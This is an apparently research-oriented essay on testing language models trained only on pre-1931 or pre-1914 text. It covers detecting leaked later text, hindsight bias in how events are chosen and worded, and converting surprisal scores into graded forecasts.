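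The questions are also demanding because a model has to connect a short modern description with what it knows, then produce a correct detail and, under the strict criterion, the year. Each event has only one question, so a different prompt or training run can change the result, as the answers about the New Deal and the Civil Rights Act show. A model may also know of a law without recognizing Wikipedia's description of it.

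The relaxed criterion can err in the other direction by crediting a good guess. If a model from 1930 answered a question about a second world war by saying that Germany fought France, the answer would be correct without any leak.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, found that such guesses can be better than chance. They gave models the date of a quarter and asked whether US economic growth had been above or below 2%. The score was how often a model rated growth above 2% as more likely for a quarter that had it than for one with lower growth, so random guessing would average 0.5. A model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, whose results it could not have known. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute this to the model's general associations with dates and periods.

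They therefore tested modern models and models that could not know the answers on the same questions. Six of the seven modern models scored higher, which is better evidence of memory than a score above 0.5. A similar control would help interpret HISTORY-EVENT, and the Ranke models, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, could provide one. If the 1913 model also gave an acceptable answer about an event in 1935, the same answer from a model with a 1930 cutoff would be weak evidence of a leak. This comparison would require the 1913 model's own corpus to be free of later text.

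### Why a weak model looks clean

A model that recalls almost nothing from before its cutoff will also recall almost nothing from leaked text. TimeCapsuleLLM answered none of the later questions correctly, but under the strict criterion it also failed every earlier question. Under the relaxed criterion, it answered 0.5% of the questions about earlier events correctly. If its corpus contained accounts of a tenth of the 1,350 later events and it recalled those at the same rate, it would give fewer than one correct answer on average, so a result of zero would be unsurprising.

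One can make a rough correction by dividing the two recall rates:

share of later events leaked ≈ recall rate after cutoff / recall rate before cutoff

The relaxed rates give 0.9 / 53.3, or 1.7%, for the tuned version of talkie and 0.6 / 20.3, or 3.0%, for the tuned TypewriterLM. TypewriterLM would then have the higher share of leaked events, even though talkie gave more correct answers about the future.

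This estimate assumes that a model recalls leaked events as easily as earlier ones. It probably doesn't, because a leaked event may appear in only one document, so the true share could be higher. Lucky guesses, however, raise the estimate. The counts are also very small. TypewriterLM's base model gives an estimate of 6.6% from about five correct answers, although it has the same pretraining corpus as the tuned model. The estimates are too uncertain to rank the models, but they show that the raw leakage rates can't be compared directly.

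Tuning makes leaks easier to find but their source harder to identify. It raised talkie's strict recall of earlier events from 2.9% to 34.5%, mostly because the tuned model is better at answering questions. But if only the tuned model recalls a later event, the source could be the original corpus or Claude, which Levine and colleagues used in the tuning. Measuring the base model's surprise at the event would help to tell which.

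### Looking for leaks in surprise scores

Surprise can be measured in a model too weak to answer questions, but average surprise over many events is a poor test for rare leaks. Talkie's average surprise is 0.467 bits per byte higher for events after its cutoff than for those before it. If 1% of the later descriptions had leaked, and this had lowered their scores to the average for earlier events, the average for all later events would have fallen by only about 0.005, from 1.605 to 1.600.

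Looking for individual descriptions with unusually low surprise would be more sensitive, but many would score low because their wording is familiar, even though the text had not leaked. Arunkumar and colleagues encountered this problem with Min-K%, a score for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. It averages the log-probabilities of the least probable 20% of the text's tokens, because even these should be fairly probable if the model was trained on the text.

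Researchers computed OLMo-2's Min-K% scores for 429 statements and sets of minutes from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. The model's training corpus is searchable, so they could check it for exact passages from each document. The scores varied mainly with the period and the type of document. Among documents of the same type and year, the scores did not distinguish documents found in the corpus from the rest.

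The search was more informative. It showed that the committee's texts in the corpus end on 2 November 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff. An exact search can miss paraphrases, but unlike a surprise score, it does not depend on how predictable the text is.

### Searching the corpus

Searching a corpus of old books for leaked modern text can produce false matches. Kocur searched his Polish texts from 1800 to 1918 for modern words, publishers' notices and later years in phrases such as "in the year 1936". Many of the apparent anachronisms really did date from the period. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in a 1914 newspaper, and a loan from 1908 had a repayment date in 1968. Others were transcription errors, such as an encyclopedia's "1289" that had become "1989".

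Kocur checked the origin of 3,978 documents and found 13 scans from lending collections that hold modern editions. The catalogue's date field had flagged none of them. A word search can also miss a modern edition that contains no recent vocabulary.

Translations also let in later text, because the catalogue of Kocur's literary source classified works by the period of the original. After training, he found 90 documents that were certainly later text, including eleven volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s, and these made up 0.04% of the corpus. Counting every doubtful case, he put the upper limit for this source at 0.38%.

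These shares are small, but their effect depends on the question. Later translations of old novels might affect a model's vocabulary without adding any information about later events. A single volume of a government journal could contain the name, date and purpose of a law. A corpus search can show that such a passage was available to the model, but finding out whether the passage had any effect requires testing the model.

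### Which tests to combine

The best evidence that a model knows of a later event is a specific correct answer together with a matching passage in the corpus. TypewriterLM's answer about Czecho-Slovakia comes close, although the day differs. Naming an obscure later law can be convincing even without a matching passage, but it does not show whether the model learned of the law from the corpus or from tuning.

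Showing that a model does not know of an event is harder. High surprise is good evidence, even for a weak model, if a careful search also finds no account of the event. A failed recall question adds much less evidence unless the model can answer similar questions about earlier events. A failure is some evidence for talkie, which recalls about half of those events under the relaxed criterion, but almost none for TimeCapsuleLLM.

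A claim of foresight also requires the corpus search, because a good guess and partly memorized leaked text can both produce low surprise and a vague but correct answer. If the search finds no later account of the event and surprise stays low across several wordings, foresight becomes the more plausible explanation. Researchers could test a suspected source by retraining the model without it, much as Liu compared models with and without the later court records. Retraining a model of talkie's size would be expensive, but a smaller model trained on the same corpus might be enough to show the effect.

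## Hindsight in the choice and wording of events

The people who test a vintage model know what happened after its training data ends, and this knowledge can affect which events they score, how they describe those events, and how they interpret the results. A surprise curve can therefore reflect hindsight even if no later text has leaked into the training data.

### Events that turned out to matter

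Editors of "On This Day" features and Wikipedia timelines choose events that proved important. They leave out ordinary days, crises that came to nothing and inventions that failed.

This selection may make the rise after the cutoff steeper. Famous events usually have more written about them than other events of the same period, so the corpus probably covers the listed events from before the cutoff unusually well. A clean corpus contains no accounts of events after the cutoff, however famous they are.

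The choice of events can also make surprise start rising a few years before a model's cutoff. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but it became famous only in the 1940s, when doctors began to use it widely. Talkie's corpus extends to the end of 1930 and probably contains very little about the discovery. Lists made today include more events that became famous years later than a list made in 1930 would have. This could contribute to the early rise that Luo and colleagues saw in some vintage models, although thin coverage of the last years before a cutoff would have the same effect.

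The recall test adds another round of selection. Luo and colleagues dropped 404 of 2,148 questions (19%) because Gemini did not answer them correctly. Such a test could exclude a scandal that newspapers covered widely in 1890 but that is obscure today, even if a vintage model could recall it accurately.

The omission of events that did not happen matters most for claims about what a model expected. Suppose a model with a 1913 cutoff has low surprise at a description of war between Britain and Germany. It might have equally low surprise at a war between Britain and Russia, because writers before 1914 imagined many possible wars. Because only the war that happened is on the list, the model's low surprise could be mistaken for foresight.

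### What contemporaries thought important

A modern list of historic events would differ little from one made at the time if people could usually recognize such events as they happened. In 2019, researchers from Microsoft and Columbia University tested whether people can do this, using 1,952,029 cables (messages between the US State Department and its embassies) from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, the department's historians selected 1,723 of them (0.09%) for the official documentary history of American foreign policy.

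The researchers estimated how important each cable had seemed to its author with a score that combined 22 pieces of information attached to the cable, such as its secrecy and whether it required the attention of the president or secretary of state. In a sample with equal numbers of selected and unselected cables, this score correlated at 0.89 with the probability of selection. In the full collection, the correlation was 0.45, and the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to be selected than the lowest-scoring ones.

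The researchers also trained a classifier on the cables from 1973 to 1978, using their subjects and all the attached information, and had it predict which cables from 1979 the historians chose. The historians chose 168 of about 322,000 cables from that year.

| | Score for importance at the time | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cables predicted to be historic | 770 | 200 |
| Correct predictions | 17 | 27 |
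| Historians' choices missed | 151 | 141 |

The classifier did better than the simple score but still missed 84% of the historians' choices. One cable with a very low rating was about a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. The review had looked like an administrative matter, but historians later saw it as part of the history of gay rights.

These figures probably understate how well one could recognize important events. Of the classifier's 173 wrong predictions, 83 concerned the same subjects as its correct ones, so the historians may have chosen another cable about the same negotiations. The test also covers only one government's messages, but it is good evidence that a list of events chosen for their later importance differs greatly from one chosen for their importance at the time.

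### Descriptions that depend on later events

A description can also contain information that nobody had when the event happened. The philosopher Arthur Danto analysed such descriptions in a 1962 article and in his book *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). He imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it down immediately. This chronicler still could not have written in 1618 that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew the war would last thirty years.

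Danto used the term "narrative sentence" for a sentence that describes an event by referring to a later one. *What did Danto show?*, a recent critique of his argument, gives the birth of Isaac Newton as another of his examples. The ideal chronicler could have recorded it only as a birth, not as the birth of a famous scientist.

According to the critique, such sentences are necessarily retrospective, but this does not make history different from other sciences. Biologists, for instance, can tell only many generations later that a population split was the start of a new species. The critique also distinguishes descriptions that are unavailable at the time because they mention a later event from those that are unavailable because the necessary concept does not yet exist. As an example of the second kind, some old astronomical photographs include black holes, but the astronomers who first looked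 at them had no concept of a black hole.

Both problems can affect a vintage model's score, but a missing concept is easier to detect because its name is often a new word. A reference to a later event can consist entirely of old words. For example, "thirty", "years" and "war" were all familiar in 1618, so a search for anachronistic vocabulary would not flag "The Thirty Years War begins".

Historians have good reasons to write such sentences. Van den Akker (2025) argues in *Knowledge and Narrative* that historical narrative is a way of knowing in its own right, and pays special attention to narrative sentences. But a sentence that is good history can still be a poor test of what a model expected.

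HISTORY-EVENT's "Civil Rights Act abolishes segregation in the USA" is a mild example of hindsight. On the day the law passed, a newspaper could report what it prohibited, but not how far it would succeed. Longer texts can contain hindsight too. Psychologists have found that Wikipedia articles about disasters made them seem more predictable after they had happened, but found no such effect for other kinds of events, such as elections.

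### One event described three ways

Even a short description of the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austrian throne, can include a lot that people learned only later. The wordings below are invented, but each uses only what a writer could have known at the time given.

| Time of writing | Description | Later events it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Headline, 28 June 1914 | Archduke Franz Ferdinand and wife shot dead in Sarajevo. | None |
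| Yearbook, early 1915 | Murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand leads to war between Austria and Serbia. | The war that began a month later |
| Summary, after 1945 | Assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand triggers First World War. | The extent of that war, and a second world war |

All three describe an event just after TypewriterLM's cutoff. The model's corpus probably includes accounts of similar murders, such as those of Empress Elisabeth of Austria in 1898 and King Umberto of Italy in 1900, so the headline reports an improbable event of a familiar kind. The summary also mentions a world war, so the model's surprise at the war counts towards the score for the assassination.

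The chain rule lets us measure the surprisal of the two parts separately. "Assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand" is 41 bytes, and the rest of the summary adds 26. Suppose the model gives the first part a surprisal of 60 bits and the second part 52 bits. The first part alone scores 1.46 bits per byte, while the whole summary scores 112 / 67, or 1.67. The surprisals are assumed, but a difference of 0.21 would be more than half of the rise in TypewriterLM's average after its cutoff.

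Putting the outcome first creates a different problem. In "First World War begins after assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand", the surprisal of the assassination is conditional on the war having begun, because the model processes the war first. It therefore doesn't measure how unexpected the assassination would have been to a reader in 1913.

Dividing by a modern reference model's score doesn't correct for hindsight and could make its effect larger. The model's training data probably contains sentences very similar to the summary, so its score is low.

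The effect on the curve depends on when the consequences occurred. Most consequences of an event in 1850 were known by 1913, so mentioning them may not raise TypewriterLM's surprise much. But a description saying that the 1919 Treaty of Versailles helped cause the Second World War combines an event before talkie's cutoff with one after it. Such descriptions would raise the curve in the last decades before the cutoff.

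### Hindsight in reading the scores

The person who interprets a score also knows what happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003) showed how strongly such knowledge can affect judgments about the past. Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes without learning which had occurred. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. For three of these groups, the stated outcome was false.

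The table gives the average estimates for the war with the Gurkhas, from groups of 20 students.

| Outcome | Estimate without knowing the outcome (%) | Estimate after being told it happened (%) |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment, with four events and several groups of students. Reporting an outcome made it seem more probable in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts seemed relevant. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to the statement that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses.

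An increase of this kind can be reasonable. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of someone drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue, putting each ball back. After two red and two blue balls, the probability of blue is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, the person can reasonably conclude that blue had been somewhat more likely than 50%. But Fischhoff and Beyth suspected that many retrospective increases were only "facile reductions" in how surprising the event seemed.

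Fischhoff's second experiment is better evidence of a bias. He told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Trying to ignore the outcome had little effect. Their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not known. In a third experiment, students who knew the outcome guessed the estimates of students who did not, and the difference was 8.7 points.

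FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the experiments and two failed ones. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues closely repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues, in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), did not replicate the original result. Both studies also examined depressive symptoms, so they may not be fully independent.

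The size of the effect in Fischhoff's original task is therefore uncertain, but the evidence for hindsight bias does not come from that task alone. By 2012, more than 800 papers had discussed the bias, with examples from medical diagnosis, labor disputes and terrorist attacks. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that extreme hindsight bias could make the past seem free of surprises.

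Surprise scores reduce this problem because software computes them without regard to what the researcher finds plausible. A vintage model is like the students who did not learn the outcome, as long as the description of the event doesn't reveal it. Hindsight still affects how people explain the scores.

Talkie's curve rises most in the 1950s and 1960s. One could attribute this to space flight, nuclear weapons and the end of the European empires, none of which was familiar in 1930. But if the curve had risen most in the 1930s and 1940s, the Depression and the Second World War would have seemed just as good an explanation. Since major events could have been found to explain either curve, the actual curve gives little support to this kind of explanation.

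Readers may apply the same kind of reasoning to individual scores. They might take low surprise at Hitler becoming chancellor in 1933 as a sign that the newspapers of 1930 contained clear warnings, or high surprise as a sign that writers had missed the danger. Historians of intelligence similarly dispute whether warning signs are always available before a failure. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, challenge the assumption that they are with a computer analysis of State Department cables from before the Iranian Revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

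### Text from the day of the event

The most direct way to avoid retrospective wording is to use newspaper reports from the day of the event. Their writers didn't know the consequences, and their editors chose stories by what seemed important that day. The reports can still contain mistakes about what happened, and many include speculation about what will follow, but both were written without hindsight.

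The main drawback of using newspaper headlines is that their style changes with the date. A headline from 1935 and one from 1995 differ in vocabulary, grammar and length, so a surprise curve based on newspapers would reflect changes in journalism as well as changes in the world.

Scanning errors are another problem. Levine and colleagues show a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in which conventional software turned "emerald green" and many other phrases into stray letters and symbols. Such errors would raise a model's surprise at a newspaper report, probably more for a reference model trained on clean web text than for talkie, whose corpus contains similar errors. Newer systems based on language models transcribe more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems tend to insert modern facts. Using one to prepare the test could bring back the hindsight that the old newspapers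 were meant to remove.

People can avoid this risk by transcribing a few hundred headlines by hand, which would take a moderate amount of work. Having a current model rewrite the headlines in a uniform style would take less work, but the model also knows how events turned out, so someone would have to compare every rewritten description with the original.

### Random samples from a contemporary record

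Sampling reports at random from newspapers, diaries or official messages avoids selecting events by their later importance. It also measures how much ordinary news surprises the model, which cannot be learned from either published curve. If surprise rises as much after the cutoff for routine reports as for famous events, the rise probably has little to do with the events' historical importance.

However, random samples contain few events that anyone wants to study. In the State Department collection, a sample of 1,000 cables would include, on average, fewer than one cable that historians later selected. Researchers could sample famous and ordinary items separately and report a curve for each, but they would again need hindsight to identify the famous ones.

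Contemporary records can also contain large changes that match no obvious event. Columbia's History Lab searched about 1.7 million cables from 1973 to 1977 for "bursts", periods of unusually heavy traffic on a subject. In the top ten bursts listed in the lab's *Machine Made History*, the first two entries concern visas and transportation, with no event identified for either, and the third is President Carter's emphasis on human rights. A random sample would include many texts about such administrative business, which would be hard to turn into descriptions of distinct events.

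No record of events is complete. A random sample from the *New York Times*, for example, would reflect what its editors thought worth printing and where the paper had correspondents.

### Non-events and near misses

To test expectations, researchers need descriptions of things that could have happened but didn't. Near misses are useful because the real event and the alternative share most of their circumstances. In February 1933, a gunman in Miami fired at President-elect Franklin Roosevelt and missed. Researchers could compare talkie's surprise at "President-elect Roosevelt escapes assassin's shots in Miami" with its surprise at "President-elect Roosevelt killed by assassin's shots in Miami".

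Plans from the time are another source of non-events. In 1936, the International Olympic Committee awarded the 1940 Summer Olympics to Tokyo, but war prevented the Games. "Tokyo hosts the 1940 Summer Olympics" is therefore a non-event that people took seriously at the time. Without the year, the sentence would also describe a real event, because Tokyo hosted the 1964 Games. Non-events therefore need dates, which again raises the problem of scoring an unfamiliar year.

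Researchers could adapt Fischhoff's materials into a more systematic design by using a short passage about a situation as an unscored prefix and then scoring four possible outcomes. Random guessing would rank the real outcome first in 25% of cases, so a much higher rate over many situations would be evidence that the model had some useful expectations. The outcomes would still need wording of similar length and familiarity.

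Inventing good alternatives takes a lot of work, and people who know what happened may write the real outcome more naturally than the others. Fischhoff chose events obscure enough that his students would not recognize them. With similarly obscure events, writers could prepare all four outcomes without knowing which one occurred, but the test would leave out the famous events that make surprise curves interesting.

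### Outcome-free descriptions

Rewriting modern descriptions to remove consequences keeps their style uniform and takes much less work than collecting old newspapers. For example, "Assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand triggers First World War" becomes "Archduke Franz Ferdinand assassinated in Sarajevo". A reviewer would check whether a well-informed person could have written each description on the day of the event.

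Software could help with this check by allowing only function words and words from a source text, as with TypewriterLM's tuning examples. Here the source would be a newspaper report from the day. This would catch many new terms, but it would miss a phrase such as "the Thirty Years War begins" if the report contained all the words.

The method fails when an event is important only because of what followed. Described without hindsight, Newton's birth is the birth of a boy in Lincolnshire, which could describe thousands of other events. A model's low surprise at that description would be no evidence of what the model knows about Newton. Leaving such events out is better than scoring descriptions that no longer identify them.

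### Fixing the list before scoring

Researchers can limit the effect of their own hindsight by publishing the list of events, the exact wording and the exclusion rules before they compute any scores. They can also state where they expect the curve to rise and what result would count against their explanation. These steps would have helped when Liu converted Chinese character variants after a first round of scoring.

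Luo and colleagues already had some of this protection because they collected every event on four Wikipedia pages instead of choosing events individually. But committing to a list in advance does not remove the hindsight already in it, including in how it describes the events.

A fixed plan also makes mistakes harder to correct. If a researcher discovers afterwards that a description has the wrong year, the sensible solution is to report the results with and without the correction.

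Historians can also interpret the curves blind. One could show them the real curve among several with the decades shuffled, without saying which is real, and ask them to explain each one. If they explain the shuffled curves just as convincingly, their explanation of the real curve deserves little weight. This takes very little effort and is more promising than asking people to ignore what they know, which Fischhoff's students could not do.

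The most useful next experiment for measuring how much retrospective wording affects a curve would be to score the same few hundred events twice, once with hand-transcribed headlines and once with modern summaries. If the curve rose with both, it would be hard to attribute the rise to either old newspaper style or later knowledge in the descriptions. If it rose much more with the summaries, researchers could add a third version that omits the outcomes, to measure how much of the difference came from including them.

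## From surprise at a text to expectations about the world

To conclude from a low surprise score that a model expected an event, one needs an argument in several steps:

1. A model's probabilities reflect the text in its corpus.
2. The text in the corpus reflects what writers of the period reported.
3. What writers reported reflects what they thought likely.
4. Therefore, low surprise at a description of a later event shows that the model expected the event.

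The premises are all roughly true, but each has exceptions that can change a score by several bits.

### Old text and the model's present

Talkie was trained to predict text from before 1931, not what newspapers would print in 1940. If researchers score "War breaks out in Europe" without a date, the model's probability covers every occasion when the sentence might have appeared, including 1870 and 1914. Low surprise could then reflect only how many wars Europe had already had.

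*NoLBERT* (2025) calls it "lookback bias" when a model trained on text from a long span of time mixes up different periods. For example, "running a program" meant organizing an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century. The paper's model avoids this by training only on text from 1976 to 1995. Vintage models can't use such a narrow window because their builders need all the old text they can get.

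Talkie shows signs of this mixing. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian who tested the model before its release describes asking it 100 times what year it was and getting a median answer of around 1860. In another answer, talkie named Buchanan as the current president and Lincoln as his likely successor.

These answers probably come from the tuned model, and the tuning may have shifted them back in time, since its examples included an etiquette book from 1859. According to the same essay, the base model has good knowledge of the 1920s. The problem may therefore be smaller for researchers who score a base model, but adding a date to the prompt is an easy precaution. A date may matter even more for TypewriterLM, because most of its corpus dates from 1800 to 1900 and was more than a decade old by 1913.

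### What gets into print

Writers report unusual events much more often than ordinary ones. The relative frequency of two kinds of event in print depends on how often each occurs and how often writers report it:

ratio in print = (ratio of occurrences) × (ratio of reports per occurrence)

Suppose that one train journey in 1,000 ends in a derailment, and that newspapers print ten reports of the derailment and only one about the 999 safe arrivals. Newspapers then report derailments ten times as often as safe arrivals, although safe arrivals happen 999 times as often. A model that learned the frequencies of these reports perfectly would assign a report of a derailment 3.3 bits less surprisal than a report of a safe arrival.

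Events that do not happen leave even less text. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the news favours events that occur and rarely mentions uninteresting events that predictably do not. For example, a newspaper has little reason to report that France and Britain remained at peace this week.

"On This Day" features and Wikipedia timelines include many wars, disasters and assassinations. Newspapers report such events heavily, so a model's surprise at them probably understates how unlikely they were.

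### What writers thought likely

Writers also discuss events they consider unlikely, sometimes because those events would be terrible. An article from 1930 arguing that another European war was impossible would contain the words "another European war", and so would an article predicting one. Both could lower a model's surprise at a short description of such a war.

The corpus also contains fiction and prophecy. H. G. Wells described cities destroyed by "atomic bombs" in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. If talkie had relatively low surprise at "Atomic bomb destroys city", the novel might be the reason. In a whole document, the surrounding text would help the model distinguish a novel from a news report, but an isolated event description gives it very little context.

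Low surprise is better evidence of an expectation if the model's surprise is much higher for alternatives that writers would have been equally likely to report, in similar words and for the same date. A forecast includes this comparison in the measurement.

### Turning scores into a forecast

One example is the question, as seen from the end of 1930, of whether at least two of Europe's great powers would go to war with each other by the end of 1940. The researcher first has to decide which countries count as great powers and what counts as a war. The question then has two possible outcomes, exactly one of which must occur.

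The unscored prompt could be "London, 31 December 1930. By the end of 1940, the great powers of Europe will have". The researcher scores two endings that are as similar as possible, then divides each ending's probability by the sum of both:

forecast for an outcome = P(its ending) / sum of P(all endings)

This step, called normalization, makes the forecasts add up to 1. The surprisals below are invented.

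| Ending | Surprisal (bits) | Probability | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| gone to war with one another | 14 | 0.000061 | 20% |
| stayed at peace with one another | 12 | 0.000244 | 80% |

The calculation needs the total surprisal of each ending, because bits per byte don't correspond to the ending's probability. The unfamiliar year "1940" is in the prompt, so its surprisal doesn't count toward the total.

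Together, the two endings have a probability of 0.03%. The rest belongs to other continuations, such as a prediction that the great powers will have disarmed. The forecast of 20% is therefore the probability of war if the text continues in one of these two ways. It can also depend on the wording, because the probability of each outcome is split among many possible phrasings. If "broken the peace" had a surprise of 9 bits and "kept the peace" 8 bits, the forecast for war would be 33%. The two forecasts average about 27%, and the difference between them gives some idea of how much the wording matters.

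Asking a model a direct question doesn't remove this problem. Nako and Jatowt (2025), in *Navigating Tomorrow*, asked modern models about more than 5,000 events, half of them real and half invented by a language model. The models generally did better when asked whether an event was likely than when asked whether it would happen, and small changes to an event's details significantly affected performance.

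### Grading the forecast

Two common scores compare a forecast with what happened. If p is the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, then for a question with two outcomes

logarithmic score = −log₂ p

Brier score = (1 − p)²

Lower scores are better for both. Germany was at war with Britain and France from September 1939, so the forecast of 20% gets a logarithmic score of 2.3 bits and a Brier score of 0.64. A forecast of 50% would have scored 1 bit and 0.25. The logarithmic score is the surprisal of the outcome, with much of the effect of wording removed. It is infinite if a forecaster gives the actual outcome a probability of zero, whereas the Brier score is then 1.

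Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe the Brier score as strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the probability it believes. If the chance of war is really 20%, a forecast of 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of 0% and 0.25 for a forecast of 50% (lower is better). The logarithmic score is also strictly proper.

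A war in 1939 doesn't show that a forecast of 20% was wrong, because events with a probability of 20% happen one time in five. The researcher needs many questions to judge a model's forecasts. If wars that the model rates at 20% occur 40% of the time, its probabilities are too low. The same comparison could show whether heavy reporting of wars has made its probabilities too high.

The questions should also be fairly independent. Paleka and colleagues warn that a forecaster can do well by betting on a single major outcome, such as the winner of a presidential election, and basing every other forecast on it. This is a serious problem for historical questions. Most questions about Europe in the 1940s depend on whether there was a war, so a model that happened to give war a high probability would seem to have foreseen dozens of events.

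Paleka and colleagues describe another problem that vintage models largely avoid. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is 2025 and that the question already has an answer can deduce that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A vintage model cannot make this deduction unless the prompt reveals that it was written after the model's cutoff date.

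### Talkie's answer about a second world war

The Decoder reports that talkie, when asked directly whether a second world war was coming, answered that one was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It also warned of lasting hatreds in Europe and named possible conflicts between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia.

Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and Italy joined the invasion of Yugoslavia in 1941. Talkie's two warnings may not show foresight, however, because newspapers had discussed both rivalries before 1931 and its corpus contains some leaked text about the Second World War. The answer also can't be graded as it stands, because "unlikely" could mean 5% or 40%, and a reader could use the warnings to credit talkie with foresight whether or not a war followed.

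A score from the base model could give a different impression than a written answer, partly because the score takes both outcomes into account, while a written answer is only one sample of the many the model could have produced. If the base model gave war a 20% probability, about one in five of its continuations that predicted either war or peace would predict war. A single continuation would therefore tell us very little about that percentage.

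The software's settings can also change how often each answer appears. Many programs have a temperature setting, T. They raise each token's probability to the power of 1/T and then rescale the results to sum to 1. If the choice between war and peace depends on a single token, a temperature of 0.5 reduces a 20% chance of war to about 6%. Someone who sampled a hundred answers at that setting would greatly overestimate the model's confidence in peace.

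Tuning can change a model's probabilities. Claude rated talkie's answers during tuning by how well they followed instructions, so a careful answer that mentioned both sides may have scored well regardless of how likely war seemed from the newspapers of 1930.

The tuned model's answers don't seem to come from a single date. Its answer about war mentions 1914–1918, but when asked about the world in 2026, talkie described steamships connecting London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days, so this prediction was decades out of date by talkie's cutoff.

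### Accuracy and distance from the cutoff

Researchers have tested whether modern models forecast worse further from their cutoffs, though over years rather than decades, and their results conflict.

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, used language models to write 31,510 questions from news articles published between 2020 and 2024. Over that period, the average accuracy of the models they tested fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions. The table shows the average yearly change in accuracy for three of the models, as a percentage of the previous year's accuracy.

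| Model | Question type | Before cutoff (%) | After cutoff (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | True or false | −4.8 | −12.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Multiple choice | −6.3 | −11.8 |
| GPT-4 | True or false | −5.8 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4 | Multiple choice | −4.2 | −18.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | True or false | −2.0 | −6.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Multiple choice | −2.2 | −1.3 |

The decline is steeper after the cutoff in four of the six rows. The results for Claude after its cutoff cover only the last eight months of 2024.

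Part of the decline is unrelated to foresight. When Dai and colleagues gave the models the article that contained the answer, accuracy was around 90%, but most models were still less accurate on more recent articles. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the models' outdated representations of language and the world. Unfamiliar language may similarly raise a vintage model's surprise.

Another weakness is that over 90% of the questions, by Paleka and colleagues' estimate, are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. One asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit. Such details can reveal the answer, and even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the true-or-false questions right. This makes the accuracy figures a poor measure of forecasting skill, though it doesn't obviously explain why accuracy falls over time.

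*FOReCAst* (2025) found no systematic decline in performance as questions moved further past a model's training cutoff. The models' performance was often flat or inconsistent over time, though one might expect GPT-2, with a cutoff in December 2017, to do better on questions about 2018 than about 2020. A model that forecasts badly at every distance from its cutoff would also show flat performance, so this result doesn't rule out a decline in better forecasters.

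Zhang and Stadie tested five newer, leading models on questions that were settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Relative to human forecasters, four of the five did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency, because a model legitimately knows more about the circumstances of events shortly after its cutoff.

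*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that supplying models with recent news sometimes improved their forecasts and sometimes made them worse, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours. Dai and colleagues found that giving Llama-3-8B articles from before its cutoff could lower its accuracy. Adding newspaper articles from December 1930 to talkie's prompt would therefore indicate the date more clearly but might not improve its forecasts.

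The researcher would also have to find those articles without hindsight. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, although it became famous only during the pandemic. A modern search engine could similarly favour articles from 1930 that seem important because of the Second World War.

### Telling a modern model to forget

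Studying past expectations would be much easier if a modern model could ignore what happened later. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) tested this by giving Llama 2, a model from Meta, excerpts from 1,000 calls between companies and investors in autumn 2019 and asking it to predict each company's risks in 2020. Even when they told the model to consider only information available by the date of the call, 6.8% of its answers contained "COVID-19", a name that did not yet exist. Without that instruction, 12.2% did.

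Sarkar and Vafa also asked the model to pick the winners of elections to the US House of Representatives. It was right 70% to 80% of the time even in races with margins of 0.5% to 2%, which they treat as unpredictable. The prompts included candidate biographies downloaded from a website after the elections. If these hinted at who had won, some of the accuracy came from the prompts instead of the training data. The COVID-19 result doesn't have this weakness.

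Close elections would make a good test for vintage models too. If talkie picked the winners of very close congressional races in the 1930s much more than half the time, leaked text would be a better explanation than foresight.

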